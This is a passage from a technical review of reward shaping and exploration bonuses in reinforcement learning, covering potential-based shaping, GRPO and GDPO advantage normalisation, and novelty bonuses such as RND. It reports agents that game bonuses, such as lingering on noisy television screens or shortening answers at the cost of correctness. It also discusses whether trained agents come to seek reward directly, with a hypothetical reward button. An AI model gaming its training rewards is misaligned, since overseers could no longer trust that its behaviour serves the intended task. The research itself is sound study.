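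Bahrpeyma lists the other conditions. The environment and the task reward must not change, each score must be available when the agent needs it, and the scores must either stay within fixed bounds or end at a set value, normally zero. The review also warns about scores that depend on the learner's internal state, such as its value estimates or stored experience. The terms may still cancel, but the guarantee then applies to a larger problem in which that state is part of the environment, and does not automatically apply to the original task.

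Even with this extension, a designer still has to find a suitable potential. Someone who already has a working novelty bonus needs a way to convert its rewards into a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a conversion in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues later proved that it protects only the first action of an attempt.

### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simple conversion. Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus as usual until the last step of the attempt and then takes it all back. In an attempt of N steps, numbered from 0, the last step carries a charge of

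F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₂/γ

where the final subscript stands for N − 2, the last step that paid a bonus. The divisions by γ act like interest, and make up for the discount on a late charge. With γ = 0.9, an attempt of four steps that pays bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0 ends with a charge of 1/0.729 + 0.5/0.81, or about 1.99. Discounted back to the start, the charge is 1.45, exactly the discounted value of the bonuses.

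The proof concerns a choice the agent makes partway through an attempt. The final deduction will cancel any bonus the agent collects from then on. It will also remove the bonuses already received, but the current action cannot change that amount. This requires that no bonus depend on actions the agent takes later, an assumption that Forbes and colleagues call "future-agnostic". Novelty bonuses satisfy it, but bonuses for "empowerment", which score a state by how much the agent's future actions could affect what happens, generally do not. The method also requires that attempts end.

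A large penalty on the last step can mislead an agent that is still learning, because the last step is often where the goal is. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a second version that subtracts the running average of past bonuses from each new one. Positive and negative bonuses then roughly balance, so the final penalty averages about zero.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalised the method by letting the designer choose when to take each bonus back. In generalised reward matching, a schedule sets what fraction of each bonus to subtract from the agent's reward at each step. The fractions for any one bonus must add up to 1, and none of a bonus may be subtracted before the agent receives it. The simplest schedules subtract the whole bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the attempt if that comes sooner. A delay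 of 0 cancels the bonus immediately, and a very long delay reproduces PBIM. Forbes and colleagues proved that generalised reward matching covers every bonus that meets their potential-based condition for leaving the best policies unchanged.

Both papers test the methods on a key-and-door game in an 8 × 8 grid. The agent receives a task reward of 1 at the goal and has at most 640 steps. The bonus is α/n, where α is a weight and n is the number of visits to a position during the attempt, counted separately with and without the key. This bonus depends on history, as a learned novelty score does, although it comes from a formula.

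The plain bonus can make delay worthwhile. By the calculation of Forbes and colleagues, waiting one step on a tile costs about 1 − γ and brings α/(n + 1). With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting pays on any tile that the agent has visited fewer than four times. These are the results for that setting:

| Treatment of the bonus | Training steps until convergence | Average steps per attempt afterwards |
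|---|---|---|
| No bonus | No convergence | 635 |
| Plain bonus | 6.1 million | 62 |
| Repayment at the end | No convergence | 635 |
| Repayment at the end, average subtracted | 1.3 million | 51 |
| Repayment after 10 steps | 1.2 million | 38 |
| Repayment after 1 step | 5.9 million | 36 |

With the plain bonus, the agent reached the goal but wasted time on the way, as the calculation predicts. Taking each bonus back after ten steps made the route much shorter and learning about five times faster. The plain bonus did little harm when it was smaller and γ = 0.99, where waiting a single step never increases the return. Attempts then took 37.3 steps, compared with 35.9 without any bonus. The evidence is limited because the reported variation is between 16 parallel processes, apparently within a single training run for each setting.

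The papers also use a cliff-walking game, in which the agent must cross a small grid without stepping off the bottom edge. The bonus comes from a trained novelty detector and was multiplied by 1,000 so that it would distract the agent. In the first paper, agents with the plain novelty bonus did not reach the goal, while agents with PBIM and the average subtracted matched those trained without a bonus. The difference was milder in the second paper, where agents without a bonus found the best route after about 500 attempts and agents with the plain bonus needed about 4,000 to earn similar rewards. Both versions with repayment after one step reliably learned the best route, which takes 13 steps. On a grid 50 columns wide, PBIM did significantly better than no bonus in the first paper, but none of the agents settled on a stable policy. With longer training in the second paper, agents without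 a bonus were among the best. The results from these games are therefore stronger evidence that repayment limits distraction than that it speeds up learning.

### Correcting one action at a time

Subtracting the bonus later failed in a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, which Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. Attempts at the game can last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99, so a bonus from the first step can grow by a factor of about 10¹⁹ before it is subtracted. The agents trained with PBIM stood still and never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus after one step worked better than waiting longer, but agents still scored significantly lower than with the plain novelty bonus.

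The paper's own method, ADOPS, drops the requirement that all bonuses cancel. It keeps running estimates of future task reward and future bonus for each state. Before adding a bonus, it checks whether the action is worse for the task than the policy's average in that state. If so, it reduces the bonus until the action's combined value is slightly below the state's. If the action is at least as good as average for the task, it raises the bonus where necessary to keep the action's combined value from falling below the state's. Otherwise, it leaves the bonus unchanged.

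For example, suppose a state is worth 1 in task reward and 0.5 in bonus, for a total of 1.5. A detour is worth 0.8 in task reward but earns a bonus of 0.6 now and 0.4 later, for a total of 1.8. The method cuts the immediate bonus from 0.6 to just under 0.3, which puts the detour's total just below 1.5. If the immediate bonus were 0.2, the detour would total 1.4 and need no correction.

The proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent algorithm meets the second condition. The first is harder to meet because value estimates are poorest early in training, so the researchers also tested a version that phases in the correction gradually.

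That version scored significantly higher than the plain novelty bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, in 20 training runs each (p = 0.038). The basic version also had a higher average than the plain bonus, but the paper reports no significant difference. Both beat a method from Behboudian and colleagues that fades the bonus to zero. When the fade was set to finish halfway through training, scores fell sharply as that point approached and never recovered, evidently because the agents still needed the bonus.

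ADOPS may succeed partly because it hardly interferes before the agent has found any task reward. If all actions appear equally worthless for the task, none appears worse than average, so the method has no basis for reducing any bonus. This also limits the method, because it can protect only the parts of the task that the value estimates already reflect.

Forbes and colleagues also prove that some safe bonuses are not potential-based. Their example is a bonus equal to the task reward, which doubles the reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues had already treated such rescaling as a separate case in 1999, so the proof does not contradict the necessity result. The practical novelty of ADOPS is that it uses value estimates for the task to permit more bonuses.

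### Partial credit for failed attempts

Taking back every bonus has a drawback for an agent that always fails, because each of its attempts returns exactly zero. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) takes back the bonus only after success. Its agents follow written instructions, such as "put a red ball next to a blue box", in BabyAI, a grid world with rooms, doors and coloured objects. The task reward comes only at the end.

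Two classifiers supply the bonus. The first detects whether the agent has just completed a simple instruction, such as going to the red ball. Mirchandani and colleagues train it in advance on labelled examples. The second, trained while the agent learns, predicts whether that simple instruction is relevant to the full one. Whenever an attempt succeeds, the system records which simple instructions the agent completed, then keeps only those that recur across successful attempts at the same full instruction. At first, the relevance classifier labels every simple instruction as relevant, so the agent has a reason to try them all.

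Each relevant simple instruction pays a bonus λ, at most once per attempt. A successful attempt repays its bonuses on the last step, with the same interest as in PBIM, so its return is the task reward alone. A failed attempt keeps its bonuses. To stop failure from paying better than success, Mirchandani and colleagues require

λ < γᴴr/G

where H is the time limit, r is the task reward for succeeding at the last possible moment, and G is the number of simple instructions. Even a failed attempt that completes all G of them then earns less than the slowest success.

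In their one-room task, H is 128 and G is 36. Success on the last step gives a reward of 2, and γ is 0.99, so λ must be below about 0.015, which is a cautious limit. If a designer knew that an attempt could complete at most four simple instructions, λ could be nine times as large. Mirchandani and colleagues recommend using such knowledge, because larger bonuses can speed up learning.

This protection does not depend on accurate classifiers. A false positive adds at most λ, the limit already allows for every simple instruction triggering its bonus, and success cancels any bonuses the agent received. But the proof compares successful attempts with failed ones, so it assumes that a good policy can succeed reliably. Suppose success is worth 1, but the best policy succeeds only half the time and otherwise receives nothing. Its expected return is 0.5, so a policy that never succeeds but always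 collects bonuses worth 0.9 would beat it.

ELLA clearly sped up learning in four of six BabyAI tasks, with three training runs each. It neither helped nor hurt in another task, which consisted mostly of going to the right object. Gains were marginal in the sixth, which had the most varied instructions, with more than 1.5 million possible. The same full instruction rarely came up twice in that task, so the relevance classifier had little to learn from.

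### Added requirements lose their effect

Because of the same invariance, a potential-based bonus cannot add a requirement to the task. If Peng and colleagues converted their style bonus to potential-based form, a fully trained character would have no more reason to walk gracefully than with no bonus. Style would not even break ties between equally good ways of reaching the target, because every best policy would receive the same bonus total. A small bonus for brevity, converted the same way, could not break ties either.

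The effect is strongest for language models that receive a score only at the end of a response. On the last step, PBIM replaces any bonus with a term that cancels the earlier bonuses. These models have no earlier bonuses, so the converted bonus is always zero.

A designer can avoid this by including the requirement in the task reward. Ng and colleagues' theorem preserves the best policies for whatever reward the designer starts with, including one that contains a style term at a chosen weight. A potential can then provide guidance towards the combined goal. However, the style term is again an ordinary bonus, with all the risks of override and false positives that the potential-based form removes. The theorem also does not show that the combined reward is the right objective.

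### Policies that have not converged

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can help only while the agent is still learning, and the invariance theorems do not cover that period. Forbes and colleagues see an advantage in subtracting the bonus late, because agents then find it hard to discover that the bonus is worthless in the long run.

The experiments show that agents can still perform badly before they reach a best policy. All the repayment schedules in the key-and-door game have the same best policies, but the trained agents needed from 36 to 635 steps per attempt. When Mirchandani and colleagues trained the completion classifier on only 100 examples, its accuracy fell to 66% and the agent failed to learn properly, although the limit on λ still applied. Metoyer's agents with the reset action, whose bonus was also a difference between successive scores, are another example.

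A false positive can do similar harm when the bonus is computed from a potential. The agent beside the misclassified object receives a large penalty as soon as it leaves, but only a small one for each step it stays. If it has never reached the goal, it has experienced the penalty for leaving but not the reward for reaching the goal. Replayed experience and rescaled rewards cause further problems in practice.

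Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 analysis by Laud and DeJong, who proved that learning can be much faster when a bonus shortens the delay between an action and an informative reward. Gupta and colleagues proved in 2022 that certain bonuses reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. These results apply to particular algorithms and well-chosen bonuses, and they do not extend to an arbitrary trained network. Bahrpeyma also cites a 2025 experiment in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well deep reinforcement learning worked, although in theory it should have made no difference.

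## How the two rewards compete during training

Metoyer's experiment with the reset action showed that training can miss the best policy for the combined reward. Training makes thousands of small updates, each based on a few attempts, and never compares whole policies. Each reward's influence on an update depends on how much that reward varies between the attempts, not on its average size.

### Why variation matters

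Methods such as PPO change the network in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, called the policy gradient. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. With J for the expected task return and B for the expected bonus total,

gradient of (J + βB) = gradient of J + β · gradient of B

The agent estimates this gradient from its own attempts. Suppose it makes several attempts at the same task, and attempt i earns a task reward tᵢ and a bonus bᵢ. Let gᵢ be the change to the network that makes attempt i more likely, and let t̄ and b̄ be the averages over the attempts. The update is then the average, over all attempts, of

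(tᵢ − t̄)gᵢ + β(bᵢ − b̄)gᵢ

The subtraction removes any reward that all the attempts share. A bonus of 100 on every attempt doesn't affect the update, but a bonus of 0 on some attempts and 0.1 on others does. If the changes gᵢ are about equally large and unrelated to each other, each reward contributes to the update in proportion to its standard deviation across the attempts.

Suppose a language model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. A preference model adds a bonus for clear writing. After multiplication by β, this bonus has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the eight attempts. If k attempts succeed, the standard deviation of the task reward is √(k(8 − k))/8.

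When none of the eight attempts succeeds, the task reward is the same for all of them, so the bonus alone determines the update and the model learns to write its wrong answers more clearly. When one attempt succeeds, the task reward has a standard deviation of about 0.33, more than six times that of the bonus, so the update mostly makes the correct attempt more likely, however badly written it is. When all eight succeed, the task reward is constant again, and the bonus makes the more clearly written correct answers more likely.

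Groups without any variation in the task reward are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all eight attempts in a group receive the same task reward with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% for a problem it solves half the time, and 66% for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the measured success rates of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would give no task signal, and even with groups of 64, 17% would give none.

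In their simulated training run, this share rose towards 100% as the model mastered its problems. A bonus that has little influence at first may therefore decide most updates later, even though β stays the same. The task reward gives some protection on problems the model has mastered, because if the bonus leads the model to start failing them, the task reward varies again and corrects it. The task reward provides no such correction on problems the model never solves.

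A bonus can also lose its influence because it varies too little. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that training is slow when the reward barely differs between a model's likely outputs, however accurately it ranks them. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the reward's variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. They also prove that the same reward model can give widely varying rewards to one language model's outputs and nearly equal rewards to another's. A style bonus that worked on one model may therefore leave another unchanged at the same β. In their experiments, training on a learned reward could work better than training on the true reward if the learned reward varied more.

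### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models to reason, adds a step. It divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the total reward r in its group:

advantage = (rᵢ − r̄) / (standard deviation of r)

In the group with one correct answer, the total reward has a standard deviation of about 0.33. After GRPO divides by this, the task reward contributes a standard deviation of 0.99 to the advantages and the bonus contributes 0.15. In a group with no correct answers, the total varies only because of the bonus, so GRPO divides by 0.05 and scales the bonus up to a standard deviation of 1. A wrong answer with a bonus 0.1 above average then gets an advantage of 2, compared with about 2.6 for the only correct answer in a group of eight.

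Lowering β does not reduce the bonus's influence when all the answers in a group are wrong. If β is a tenth as large, the bonus's standard deviation falls to 0.005, but GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as before. β still controls the bonus's influence in groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) derives this cancellation for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 30 competition problems without the answers. The task reward was 1 for agreeing with the most common answer among eight attempts and −1 for disagreeing. A formula computed the bonus from how the model's uncertainty changed during its response. Gwak and Ritter limited the bonus to between −0.05 and 0.05, so it could never rank a minority answer above a majority one. But when all eight attempts agreed, the bonus alone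 set the advantages, at full strength, even if the shared answer was wrong.

Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 27.6% with the learned bonus, 26.0% with a random bonus and 25.5% with no bonus. The confidence intervals for the gains over both alternatives include zero, so the experiment does not show that the content of the bonus helped. Gwak and Ritter suggest a stricter control that shuffles the real bonuses among the attempts that agree with the majority. This would preserve the size and spread of the bonuses but remove their connection to particular responses.

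Division can also exaggerate a small difference within a single reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system rewarded according to the share of people who named an item. If the only hit in a group is an item that one person in 40 named, it gets the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 named. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. The paper treats this divergence as a worst case, because training with an added control on length succeeded on another model.

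Learned bonuses are especially vulnerable because part of the variation in their scores is error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that when responses are about equally good, division magnifies noise in their scores until it looks like a real difference in quality. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when the reward came from a preference model, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the error of the scaled update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

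Evidence from training on a single reward suggests that the division often makes little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems for 80 steps, using four variants of the method, including one without the division. The results were within four percentage points of each other. However, the experiment had no second reward that the division could scale up.

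Another method, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The bonus alone would determine the updates from those groups, so discarding them is useful if the bonus tends to mislead the model. But discarding the groups with only right answers also removes updates in which a style requirement could take effect without competing with the task reward.

### Scaling each reward separately

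*MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when GRPO trains on a sum of rewards, the reward with the highest variance has the most influence on the advantages. To correct this, it adjusts each reward's weight according to that reward's variance. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar remedy and identifies a further problem with dividing the sum by its standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes two attempts and can earn two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so an answer that earns both rewards gets no more credit than an answer that earns one. The rewards can also cancel out. If three attempts earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, all three totals are 1 and the model learns nothing from them.

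GDPO first subtracts the group average from each reward and divides by that reward's own standard deviation. It then adds the weighted results and rescales the sums using the average and standard deviation across the whole batch of problems. In the example with two attempts, totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41 before the final rescaling, twice the values for totals of 0 and 1.

The next table shows the standard deviation that each reward contributes to the advantages under the three treatments, for the model with the bonus for clear writing. The calculation assumes that clarity is unrelated to correctness. The GDPO column uses a bonus weight of 0.1 and leaves out the final rescaling.

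| Correct answers out of 8 | No division: task / bonus | GRPO: task / bonus | GDPO: task / bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0.05 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.33 / 0.05 | 0.99 / 0.15 | 1 / 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.50 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.10 | 1 / 0.1 |
| 8 | 0 / 0.05 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0.1 |

With GDPO, a weight of 0.1 gives the bonus the same strength in every group, including those where the task reward is constant. The drawback is that the original spread of the bonus no longer matters, so preference model scores that differ by only 0.001, entirely because of noise, have the same influence as scores that differ by 0.5.

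Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on calling software tools, with one reward for correct calls, ranging from −3 to 3, and another of 0 or 1 for the required format. These are the averages over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
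| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The version without the division learned to make correct calls but never learned the format. One likely reason is that the format reward has a smaller range than the correctness reward. Without the division, groups in which only the format varies produce small updates, and the larger differences in correctness dominate training. Removing the division therefore helps keep a small bonus from overriding the task, but it can also keep the model from learning a requirement that has a small reward.

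The second experiment used mathematics problems and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With both methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. The variance argument explains part of this. If one of 16 attempts is correct and half are short enough, the standard deviation is 0.24 for correctness and 0.5 for length. But GDPO gives both rewards the same spread, and the model still learned to shorten its responses first. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being the easier objective.

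Correctness recovered more fully with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to decline again after about 400 steps. The model's accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. With GRPO, the length requirement overrode part of the task, yet 10.8% of responses still broke the length limit, compared with 6.5% with GDPO.

Lowering the weight on length did not reliably restore the balance. In a seven-billion-parameter model, reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear increase. Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer had a larger effect:

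| Training of the larger model | AIME accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When only correct answers can receive the length reward, it no longer determines the updates by itself in groups with no correct answers. In groups with some correct answers, short correct answers earn 2, long correct answers earn 1 and incorrect answers earn 0. The model therefore gains no reward by giving up quickly.

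GDPO's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On two of the easier benchmarks, the larger model was slightly more accurate with ordinary GRPO. In a coding experiment with separate rewards for passing tests, staying short and avoiding crashes, programs from both methods passed similar shares of tests, but GDPO's crashed less often. These experiments used only fixed rules as rewards, so they do not test how GDPO handles noise in a learned bonus.

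### Bonuses that change during training

When a bonus network changes during training, the variation in its scores changes too. For example, a novelty bonus typically shrinks over time, so at a fixed β the task reward comes to dominate, which is appropriate if the bonus is meant as guidance.

Running normalisation can undo this fading. If a designer divides the bonus by its recent standard deviation, and that deviation falls from 1 to 0.1 during training, the division makes the remaining bonus ten times larger. If the designer normalises the combined reward instead, the bonus determines the divisor while it is large, so a task reward that the agent finds early counts for little. The same task reward counts for more after the bonus has shrunk. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the two rewards separately and considering separate normalisation where the size of the bonus matters.

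Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose an agent stores a bonus of 0.5 when it first enters a room, but the novelty network would later give that room only 0.02. If the algorithm reuses the stored bonus, the agent keeps learning that the room is worth visiting. If it recomputes the bonus, the agent's value estimates have to follow a target that changes whenever the novelty network does.

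A potential-based bonus adds another difficulty because its guarantee depends on successive terms cancelling. Suppose a stored step led from a state with a potential of 1 to a state with a potential of 2. With γ = 0.9, its bonus was 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. If the network now gives the two states potentials of 3 and 4, recomputing both terms gives 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, a valid potential-based bonus under the current potentials. Updating only the second term gives 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, and the terms no longer cancel.

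Keeping the original bonus of 0.8 preserves the guarantee and an accurate record of what the agent received. But the buffer then mixes bonuses from many versions of the network, so the value estimates still have no stable target. Bahrpeyma suggests freezing the potential for a period, then emptying or reweighting the buffer when the potential changes, though this reuses less experience. The review found no controlled study comparing these options. Algorithms that learn only from fresh attempts avoid the problem of stored bonuses, but their reward still changes between updates.

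Some methods create a feedback loop by computing the bonus from the agent's own value estimates and then updating those estimates with rewards that include the bonus. According to Bahrpeyma, existing analyses of this loop cover agents that store their values in a table, but not deep networks that learn from replayed experience.

Separate value estimates make some of these problems easier to manage. Because returns add up, an agent can estimate future task reward and future bonus separately:

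value of the sum = value of the task reward + β · value of the bonus

A change in the bonus network makes only the bonus estimate outdated. Separate estimates also make it possible to check whether an action is good for the task itself. ADOPS, which corrects the bonus one action at a time, relies on this check. However, if the agent adds the two advantages before each update, the reward that varies more still has more influence.

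### Whether the reward becomes the agent's goal

The proofs about best policies describe an agent that maximises the combined reward. Some AI alignment researchers argue that agents trained with policy gradients need not learn to do this. The reward determines only how much more or less likely each update makes an attempt, and it strengthens the processing in the network that led to rewarded actions. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to recognise rubbish and pick it up without choosing any action because it expects reward. If it later found a button that delivered reward directly, its training would have given it no habit of pressing it.

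Training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for agents that pursue anything that always accompanied the reward. If the goal was the only red object during training, an agent that heads for red objects earns as much as one that seeks reward. Theorems about convergence to the best policy do not settle whether training produces reward-seeking agents, because they assume that the agent explores far more thoroughly than real agents do.

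The argument has limits, because an agent that happens to press the button early in training becomes more likely to press it again. Agents that plan by searching for high reward may also behave differently from those that have only learned habits. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward that is already present. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

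By this argument, the scores an agent encounters during training matter more than the highest score a learned bonus can give. In the earlier example, a classifier mistook an object for the finished task. An agent that never encounters that object during training gets no direct reinforcement for staying beside it, whatever the bonus's weight. But if the agent encounters it often and rarely reaches the goal, it may learn to stay even when the weight is so low that leaving is still the best policy.

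Developers usually stop computing the bonus after training, but the behaviour it reinforced remains in the network. A chat model can therefore keep writing clearly without a preference model scoring each response, and an exploring agent can keep making detours that no longer bring any reward.

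## Game experiments with exploration bonuses

Games are convenient for testing whether a bonus overrides its task because they have exact scores. Researchers can train one agent on the score alone and another on the score plus a bonus, then compare their scores. Most of these experiments use novelty bonuses to guide the agent toward a higher score, so a bonus that lowers the final score has failed. The results are weaker evidence about bonuses that represent something people value, such as clear writing, because nobody needs the finished agent to seek novelty. Motif is a partial exception because its game bonus comes from a language model's preferences.

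### How random network distillation works

Most of the experiments use random network distillation (RND), the novelty detector from Burda and colleagues in which one network learns to predict the output of another, whose random weights are frozen. Suppose the frozen network outputs 0.3 and −0.5 for a screen, and the learning network predicts 0.1 and 0.1. The bonus is then 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. After the agent has met many similar screens, the prediction might be 0.28 and −0.46, and the bonus falls to 0.002. Real networks use the same calculation with many more numbers.

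The frozen network's output has no meaning and serves only as a prediction target. The size of the prediction error roughly indicates how often the agent has seen similar screens. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the learning network on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images constant. The more examples of the other digit the training set contained, the smaller the network's error on new images of that digit.

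The learning network could in principle learn to copy the frozen one on every possible screen, and then nothing would count as novel. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training does not generalise that far, but *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the fading of the bonus over time as a serious drawback, along with the need to choose the random weights properly. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target from a normal distribution, instead of using one fixed output, to make the bonus more consistent. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold when a neural network produces them.

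Another limitation is that the agent has to visit a state before it can receive the bonus there. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus to the agent's value estimates instead of its rewards, so the bonus can raise an action's estimated value before the agent has tried it.

Burda and colleagues stop the task return when the game ends but let the bonus return continue into the next game. If the bonus return stopped too, an agent attempting a dangerous jump towards a secret room would risk losing all future bonuses, and might learn not to try. The task return has to stop because the agent could otherwise repeatedly collect an easy reward near the start and lose on purpose. The agent therefore keeps separate value estimates for the two rewards.

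These are the final average scores on six Atari games with sparse rewards. The third column of scores is for an older type of bonus, based on errors in predicting the next screen:

| Game | Score only | With RND | With next-screen prediction | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
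| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

RND produced large gains in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture and made little difference in the other three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, seeking novelty also tends to raise the score, because an agent has to collect keys and open doors to see new rooms. Agents trained there on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

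Once the trained agents had collected all the task reward they could reliably get, they often kept playing with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The score does not explain this behavior, but Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This fits the account in which the bonus determines the training updates wherever the task reward has stopped varying.

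The opposite failure occurred with the keys. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any door but works only once. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, giving up the immediate reward for opening nearer ones. The novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for that lost reward, so the agents rarely stumbled on the right strategy.

### The noisy television

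The older type of bonus rewards the agent for errors in predicting the next screen. Its well-known weakness is that if the next screen is partly random, even the best possible predictor keeps making errors, so the agent keeps receiving the bonus. The usual example is a television showing random channels, which the agent would watch indefinitely.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested a prediction-error bonus in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random, slowed learning drastically, though some agents still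 learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

The television gives a bonus at every step, so the bonuses can add up to the large totals that the loss bound allows. But the experiment mainly shows a delay in learning. It does not establish which policy was best for the combined reward, and each curve averages only three runs.

A similar trap appeared in Montezuma's Revenge, although the game had no added television. Burda and colleagues used a version that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. When an agent stands near the boundary between two rooms, a repeat can determine whether it crosses, so the next screen is unpredictable. The agent with the next-screen bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400, while the agent with no bonus scored 2,497.

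*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews earlier attempts to solve the noisy-TV problem. An early idea was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, so that the agent earns nothing for watching pure noise, which never becomes more predictable. Burda and colleagues think such methods require too much computation to use at scale. Another approach trains the network to guess which action led from one screen to the next, and then predicts only the features useful for that guess. The network can then ignore a television that changes by itself, but not one the agent controls with a remote, as in the maze. Counting visits works in small grid worlds but not in environments where the agent rarely sees the same state twice. The paper's own method estimates how much of the prediction error is irreducible noise.

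RND avoids one source of the problem because its frozen network always gives the same output for the same screen. But a television can also show screens that are new to the agent. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a maze where the agent carries the television and can watch it at any time. RND gave its highest bonuses for watching the television. Adding a memory that scores how novel each prediction error is, compared with earlier errors, reduced the distraction. Agents with this memory averaged a task return of 0.9 over five runs, compared with 0.85 for agents with no bonus. None of the other bonuses tested did better than no bonus.

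### Where bonuses helped and hurt across Atari games

Papers that introduce a new bonus usually differ in their learning algorithm, the length of training and the games they report. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed these differences by testing several bonuses on the same agent, a strong game-playing system called Rainbow, and training every version for 200 million frames. The bonuses included RND, one based on predicting the next screen, and an older one based on pseudo-counts.

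A pseudo-count estimates how many times the agent has seen something similar to the current screen. A trained model assigns the screen a probability, then assigns it a higher one after training on it once more. If the probability rises by a factor of g, the pseudo-count is 1/(g − 1), and the bonus is one divided by the square root of the pseudo-count. A 10% rise gives a pseudo-count of 10 and a bonus of about 0.32, while a 1% rise gives a pseudo-count of 100 and a bonus of 0.1.

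The simplest method tested was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action on a small share of its steps (1% after an initial period). It did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge, where all the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points. The old pseudo-count bonus reached about 5,000, matching the newer ones.

Success in that game did not predict success in others. On five of the six games with difficult exploration, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy, and on Gravitar ε-greedy was clearly better than the other methods. In the easy games, such as Asterix and Space Invaders, pseudo-counts lowered the score in every game except Seaquest, while RND and the prediction bonus only matched ε-greedy. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights and leaves the reward unchanged, was the most consistent method overall.

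Taïga and colleagues conclude that some games were considered hard exploration problems only because earlier agents were weak. A 2020 version of the work, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, suggests that changes in network architecture may explain recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge better than new bonuses do.

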